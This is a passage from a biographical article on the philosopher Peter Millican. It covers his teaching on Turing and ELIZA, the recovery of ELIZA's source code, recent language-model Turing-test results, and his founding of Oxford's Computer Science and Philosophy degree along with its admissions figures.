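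Someone can doubt the Turing test and still side with Turing against Searle. Blockhead shows that whether a machine is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers, not just on how good they are. This leaves open that a machine with the right kind of program would be intelligent, whereas Searle's argument, if it works, rules out every program.

Turing's best-known prediction was quite modest. He expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would correctly identify the machine no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested current systems against much the same standard. Each interrogator held two five-minute typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then judged which was the person. The participants were students in San Diego and people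 recruited online.

| System | Interrogators chose it as the human | Interrogators were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, same instruction | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, without the persona | 21% | 79% |

The first two easily beat Turing's figure, about 25 years later than he expected. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, missed it by only seven percentage points, which suggests that meeting his forecast never required much intelligence. A perfect imitation of a person should win about half the time, but GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time, so interrogators judged it human more often than the real people it was compared with. The experiment supports Millican's view that Turing's prediction was plausible, and also his doubts about the test. It doesn't test French's strongest claim, which concerns interrogators who know exactly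 what to ask.

Millican has published little about language models or the risks of AI since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and has mostly discussed the subject in teaching and public talks. In August and September 2024 he gave a masterclass at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), which NTU's *Elite AI mentors, masterclasses, industry attachment* describes as covering the philosophical foundations of AI. A more recent National University of Singapore talk, *Can Machines Think*, was to end by asking whether AI systems could become conscious and might deserve moral consideration. The announcement doesn't give his answer. Before ChatGPT, he also discussed AI with guests as host of Oxford's Futuremakers podcast.

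### ELIZA and Elizabeth

ELIZA, the other subject of his seventh lecture, is usually called the first chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum developed it at MIT in the mid-1960s. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained that the program looks for keywords in what the user types, and that each keyword has rules for taking the sentence apart and building a reply. His most famous set of rules, a script called DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions.

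In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman tells DOCTOR "You are not very aggressive" and adds, after a "but", that she thinks it doesn't want her to notice. The program keeps only the words before "but". It changes "you" to "I", giving the ungrammatical "I are not very aggressive", which matches a pattern of "I are" with any words before and after it. The program then copies the words after "I are" into a ready-made reply and prints "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE".

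Soon afterwards she types "You are afraid of me", which fits the same pattern. The program moves on to the next reply on its list and answers "DOES IT PLEASE YOU TO BELIEVE I AM AFRAID OF YOU". When she types only "Bullies", which contains no keyword, ELIZA brings back something from earlier in the conversation and asks whether this has to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The program has no information about what a bully or a boyfriend is, though its question looks like insight into a frightened woman's life. Unlike Blockhead, ELIZA doesn't need a stored reply for every remark, because one pattern covers any sentence of the right form. A short script can therefore keep a conversation going for quite a while.

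Millican wrote his own ELIZA-style program, Elizabeth, in 2000. Shrager's website on ELIZA's descendants, *The Genealogy of ELIZA*, describes Elizabeth as "a more powerful ELIZA" for attracting humanities students to computing. Elizabeth's script is a text file with one rule per line. Some rules change the user's words before the program looks for keywords, others supply replies, and others tidy up the reply before it appears. A student could, for example, add a rule that turns "mum" into "mother", so that a single keyword covers both.

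Bayan Abu Shawar and Eric Atwell, computer scientists at Leeds, compared Elizabeth with the chatbot ALICE in 2002. They noted that Elizabeth could apply its rules repeatedly to a sentence, which let it do tasks such as analysing grammar. That also made it a good introduction to programming, since a student who wants a better conversation has to think about the order in which the rules run. Oxford still uses Elizabeth in its work with schools and prospective students.

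### *Inventing ELIZA*

Many people wrote their own versions of ELIZA, partly because Weizenbaum never published the program itself. His 1966 paper described the method and included the DOCTOR script. Bernie Cosell used that description to write a version in the programming language Lisp, and many people came to believe that the original was in Lisp too.

In *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, Shrager (2021) describes how he found ELIZA's original source code. He searched Weizenbaum's papers at MIT remotely, with the help of the archivist Myles Crowley, and the first folder they opened in a set labelled "Computer Conversations" contained a complete listing. The program was written in MAD-SLIP, a now obscure language, and its main program was only about 230 lines long. Weizenbaum's estate allowed the team to release the code into the public domain.

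Weizenbaum had written that ELIZA returned to earlier remarks when "a certain counting mechanism" was in a particular state. The code shows that this mechanism is a counter that repeatedly runs from 1 to 4. If it is at 4 when the user types something without a keyword, ELIZA brings back the oldest remark it has stored, if there is one. The code also explains how DOCTOR handled the woman's sentence about aggression. The program divides sentences at the word "but" as well as at commas and full stops, the only dividers Weizenbaum had mentioned.

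The search led to *Inventing ELIZA*, a book by Ciston, Berry and colleagues that MIT Press published in July 2026. It follows the program's development from 1965 to 1968 and prints the recovered code with scripts that had been missing for decades. Ciston, Berry and colleagues work in critical code studies, reading source code closely as a historical text, much as a critic reads a poem. *Reading ELIZA* (Marino and Berry, 2024) describes weekly conversations about the code and the programs that came after it.

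The book's main correction is that ELIZA was a general system for running scripts, and DOCTOR was just one of those scripts. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), in a post that Millican co-signed, list other scripts for teaching arithmetic, for psychiatric research at Massachusetts General Hospital and for parodying Richard Nixon. They count at least five major versions of ELIZA. The later ones could run several scripts at once and let users edit them during a session. Teachers at MIT and Harvard used the system in their courses.

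This changes the popular story more than the historical record, since Weizenbaum himself wrote in 1967 that DOCTOR was one member of a family of programs. The stronger claim, that ELIZA was a sophisticated platform, depends mostly on the later versions, whose source code nobody has found. Historians know roughly what these versions did from progress reports and user documents, including a 1968 manual for scriptwriters, but can't read the code to see how they did it. Berry and colleagues fear that today's AI systems, including ChatGPT and Claude, will leave equally poor records.

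In the archive of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, the team also found printouts of real people talking to ELIZA, from an experiment published in 1967. Before this find, the only known conversation with the original ELIZA was the one in Weizenbaum's paper, which Shrager thinks Weizenbaum almost certainly made up or heavily tidied. The exchange about bullies therefore illustrates the rules well but is a poor guide to how well ELIZA usually did.

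Millican's share of the book is hard to identify because all eight authors take joint credit. In the 2021 announcement, however, Shrager thanked Millican for studying the code, taking part in the team's discussions and helping to create the web page.

James Gleick reviewed the book alongside Sherry Turkle's *Artificial Intimacy* in *The New York Review of Books* of 5 November 2026. In the version on his website, *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick (2026) writes that nobody had properly told ELIZA's history before. He found the book "partly arcana for specialists" but "a pleasure to read", and saw it as a cautionary tale. He recalls that Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew how the program worked, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Gleick sees the same delusion in the biologist Richard Dawkins, who decided after long conversations with Anthropic's Claude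 that it must be conscious.

The secretary's story is good evidence that people attribute minds to programs far too easily, and a reason to be wary of impressions like Dawkins's. The story doesn't show that Claude isn't conscious, because a conscious machine would presumably make the same impression. Claude also works very differently from a 230-line program that swaps pronouns. To get further, one would have to ask what goes on inside the machine, as the Blockhead thought experiment also shows.

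## Oxford, the joint degree and present posts

Millican proposed the Computer Science and Philosophy degree, and he gives his Turing lectures to its students. The degree took its first students in 2012, seven years after he left Leeds.

He came to Oxford in 2005 as Gilbert Ryle Fellow in Philosophy at Hertford College. The post is a tutorial fellowship, whose holder teaches the college's undergraduates in very small groups, usually alongside work for the wider university. Hertford shared him with Oriel College for two years, according to the University of Oxford's podcast site. In 2007 he became Reader in Early Modern Philosophy, which covers roughly the period from Descartes to Kant. A reader ranks just below a professor and earns the title mainly through research. He became Professor of Philosophy in 2010.

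Millican kept teaching undergraduates after both promotions. Hertford College says he normally tutors its first-year students in general philosophy and Turing, and older students in subjects that include logic and language and the philosophy of religion. He also coordinated the college's course in philosophy, politics and economics for 13 years.

### The case for the degree

At Leeds, Millican had taught computing to humanities students, mostly as an extra. At Oxford he wanted a full joint degree in philosophy and computing, and he built a website, PhiloComp.net, to argue for it.

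The University of Oxford's *New degree in Computer Science and Philosophy announced* gave two reasons for combining the two subjects. The first was that they overlap, since artificial intelligence, robotics and information ethics belong partly to each, and both study how to represent information and reason from it. The second was that graduates would be employable, since they could design efficient programs and also analyse complicated ideas and explain them in clear prose.

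The common ground between philosophy and computing is a better reason for the joint degree than employment, because the employment argument would support a degree in computing and history almost as well. Philosophers use logic, for example, to work out whether a conclusion follows from its premises. An engineer who has to show that a program can never reach a dangerous state needs the same kind of proof, written precisely enough for a computer to check.

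Oxford's more recent course literature puts more emphasis on artificial intelligence. The *Computer Science and Philosophy Course Information Sheet for entry in 2025* argues that society needs people who understand the technology and can think critically about its consequences. It adds that future philosophers should ideally use AI in their own work, which is similar to what Millican used to tell humanities students at Leeds about programming.

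### Getting it approved

Oxford's colleges choose their own undergraduates and provide much of their teaching, so the degree needed colleges willing to offer places as well as two willing departments. Eight colleges had agreed by the time of the announcement: Balliol, Hertford, New College, Oriel, St Catherine's, St Hugh's, St John's and University College. The announcement also invited sixth-formers to a taster day on 14 March, almost certainly in 2011, because applications for a 2012 start closed that autumn.

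The 2011 edition of Oxford's examination regulations provided for Honour Moderations, a first-year examination with classed results, in the new subject. Amendments replaced this with a Preliminary Examination, which has no classes, from 1 October 2012, so the first students never sat Honour Moderations. The change came jointly from the Philosophy Faculty and the science division that includes computing, and needed the approval of the university's Education Committee.

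Oxford's joint degree in Computer Science and Philosophy opened in 2012, the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, with eight students, four of them at Hertford. It was the university's first new philosophy degree in 39 years.

The Institute for Ethics in AI, an Oxford research institute, says that Millican "proposed and in 2012 established" the degree. St Catherine's College says that its own tutors were instrumental in establishing it. Both are probably right. Nobody seems to dispute that Millican proposed the degree, but he could not have committed two departments and eight colleges to it alone.

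### What the students do

Students apply for a four-year course but can leave with a BA after three. In the first year they study algorithms, discrete mathematics, probability, proof systems and two styles of programming. The core philosophy courses may include general philosophy, topics in logic and probability, and "Alan Turing on computability and intelligence". They sit three examinations in computer science and two in philosophy.

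The Turing course does the most to connect the joint degree's two subjects. The University of Oxford's *Computer Science and Philosophy* (2015) calls it a bridging course. Students study a mathematical result and a philosophical argument, both by Turing, and can ask how far the result supports the argument.

In the second year, half the work is philosophy. A quarter is compulsory computer science, including models of computation and a group project that a company may sponsor, and the rest is computing options such as compilers or databases. Third-year students can give either subject between 25% and 75% of their time, but must take at least three examinations in philosophy. A student could, for example, take machine learning and the ethics of artificial intelligence in the same year, learning how a system picks up patterns from past decisions and asking whether it is fair to use such a system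 on job applicants.

Students need at least an upper second-class result to go on to the fourth year. For each fourth-year philosophy course, they sit a three-hour examination and write a 5,000-word essay. They can also do a computing project or a philosophy thesis.

After the first year, how well the subjects connect depends a good deal on the student's choices. The outline for 2025 entry lists many options that involve both subjects, but no further compulsory course like the one on Turing. A student who chose databases and early modern philosophy would get a sound education in each but might have few chances to use one in the other.

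### Who gets in

The University of Oxford's *2025-26 Admissions feedback summary for Computer Science, Maths and Computer Science* (2026) gives figures for the degree and two related courses. Oxford expects all candidates to sit the Mathematics Admissions Test (MAT), which is marked out of 100.

| | Computer Science and Philosophy | Computer Science | Mathematics and Computer Science |
|---|---|---|---|
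| Applications | 118 | 531 | 564 |
| Shortlisted | 46 | 144 | 206 |
| Offers | 15 | 58 | 90 |
| Average MAT score, all applicants | 37.5 | 38.9 | 47.7 |
| Average MAT score, those with offers | 51.0 | 65.3 | 76.5 |

About one in eight applicants for Computer Science and Philosophy received an offer, compared with one in nine for Computer Science alone. The 15 offers for the joint course may overstate the number of places on it, because Oxford included offers to joint applicants who received a place on a single-subject degree instead. This happened 16 times across the two joint degrees.

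Applicants for the joint course did about as well on the mathematics test as applicants for Computer Science, but those who won offers scored 14 points lower than their Computer Science counterparts. This is probably because tutors were also selecting for ability in philosophy, and a mathematics test can't measure how well someone handles an unfamiliar argument. Tutors shortlisted a larger share of the joint applicants (39% against 27%), who typically have separate interviews in each subject. With only 15 offers, a few unusual candidates could also change the average considerably.

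The course has stayed small. According to the University of Oxford's *Computer Science and Philosophy*, it took an average of 12 students a year from 2022 to 2024, and 10% of applicants were successful. Emagister's *Computer Science and Philosophy*, a course directory's copy of older Oxford figures, gives 13 students and 11% for 2017 to 2019. Both sets of figures suggest roughly 120 applicants a year, and the latest round had 118. So excitement about AI since 2022 doesn't seem to have brought the degree many more applicants.

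Millican writes that the joint degree has "continued to thrive", with 12 colleges now offering places and Hertford still offering significantly more than any other. That is fair if thriving means lasting and attracting good students. But 12 students across 12 colleges average one per college, and a student at a college other than Hertford may well be the only one taking the degree in their year there.

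The entry requirements also limit who can benefit. Candidates need no background in computing or philosophy, but those taking A levels need at least an A in mathematics. Oxford also expects them to take Further Mathematics if their school offers it. From 2022 to 2025, 96% of the A-level students who received offers for its computer science courses, including joint courses, had taken it. Many of the humanities students Millican taught at Leeds could not have applied. The Oxford degree teaches both subjects in depth, but to far fewer students than took the Leeds electives, which introduced only one of them.

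Hertford has appointed other people to work on the joint degree and in related areas, which is evidence that the degree has become established. The University of Oxford's *Hertford College* lists Theodor Nenu as a lecturer and project officer in Computer Science and Philosophy, and Carissa Véliz, who is known for her work on privacy and the ethics of AI, as a second tutorial fellow in philosophy. Oxford's course page also quotes a student, Ewen, who had never done philosophy before and "loved every second of it", but this is weaker evidence because a recruitment page is unlikely to quote an unhappy student.

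### Lectures, podcast and seminars

Far more students heard Millican in General Philosophy, the introductory lectures for all of Oxford's philosophy degrees, which he gave every year from 2006–07 to 2018–19. The eight lectures in the 2018 series began with a historical introduction, then covered matter, mind, scepticism, personal identity and free will, and ended with God and morality. They included both induction and free will, the subjects of his own research on Hume.

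Oxford put the lecture recordings, slides and handouts online, so anyone can take much of the course without applying. Its podcast site lists 133 items under Millican's name, including several series on Hume.

In October 2018 he began hosting Futuremakers, a university podcast in which he usually questioned three Oxford researchers at once. The first season had ten episodes on artificial intelligence. One started from a well-known 2013 Oxford estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation, and Michael Osborne, who had co-written it, was on the panel. Others covered biased algorithms, medicine, banking, China's progress and what AI might mean for the future of humanity. The second season, in 2019, was on climate change, and Millican went to the Bank of England to interview Mark Carney, then its governor.

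The third season covered the history of pandemics, from the plague of Athens to Ebola, and came out between December 2020 and January 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. It closed with a discussion of Covid-19 and "Disease X", the name for an unknown future epidemic. The guests included Sarah Gilbert, who led the development of Oxford's Covid vaccine.

The podcast won a gold award from the Council for Advancement and Support of Education (CASE), an international association for university publicity and fundraising staff. Some accounts date the award to 2019, but CASE lists it under 2020, which is probably right. A later award was for a season that did not involve Millican. CASE's *Futuremakers* describes that season as a nine-episode series on brain and mental health, launched in July 2023 and hosted by the psychiatrist Belinda Lennox. It had 21,500 listens on three platforms, which gives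 a rough idea of the podcast's reach, but not of the audience for Millican's own seasons.

From 2019 Millican also organised seminars on ethics in AI, the first public activities associated with the then-new Institute for Ethics in AI. Like the podcast, they had a small panel from different fields. In "Does AI threaten Human Autonomy?", which Oxford put online in December 2020, he appeared with Jonathan Pugh, Jessica Morley and Carina Prunkl. Another seminar was about how universities should teach the ethics of AI. A third, online from July 2021, was about responsible publication, and whether researchers should release work that other people could misuse.

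### Present posts

Millican now works in two countries. In October 2026 Hertford College listed him as Tutorial Fellow in Philosophy, Gilbert Ryle Fellow and Professor of Philosophy, and as Head of Education and Outreach at the Institute for Ethics in AI. Oxford's philosophy faculty had listed the same professorship and fellowship in September.

His other job is at the National University of Singapore (NUS). NUS's *Faculty* (2020), a staff list last updated on 15 October 2026, lists him as a professor in the philosophy department, "half-time with Oxford". It gives his research areas as early modern philosophy, and computing and philosophy, the same pairing he had at Leeds.

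Millican most likely started at NUS in the late summer of 2024. *Beall from Notre Dame to NUS* (2024), published on the philosophy news site *Daily Nous* on 7 October, reported that NUS had "recently" hired him half-time. The web address of his photograph on the staff list dates it to August 2024, when the Singapore academic year begins. *Daily Nous* got the news from Hsueh Qu, the Hume scholar who finds a justification of induction in the *Enquiry*. Qu has worked at NUS since 2015, so Millican now has a colleague who shares his main research interest and part of his view.

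His masterclass at NTU, a university separate from NUS, ran from 14 August to 18 September 2024. It was the first in NTU's Turing AI Scholars Programme, which offers selected computing students a scholarship, mentors and work experience abroad. NTU's *Unlocking the Secrets of AI* (2024), published two days before the masterclass began, introduced him as the founder of Oxford's Computer Science and Philosophy degree and did not mention NUS.
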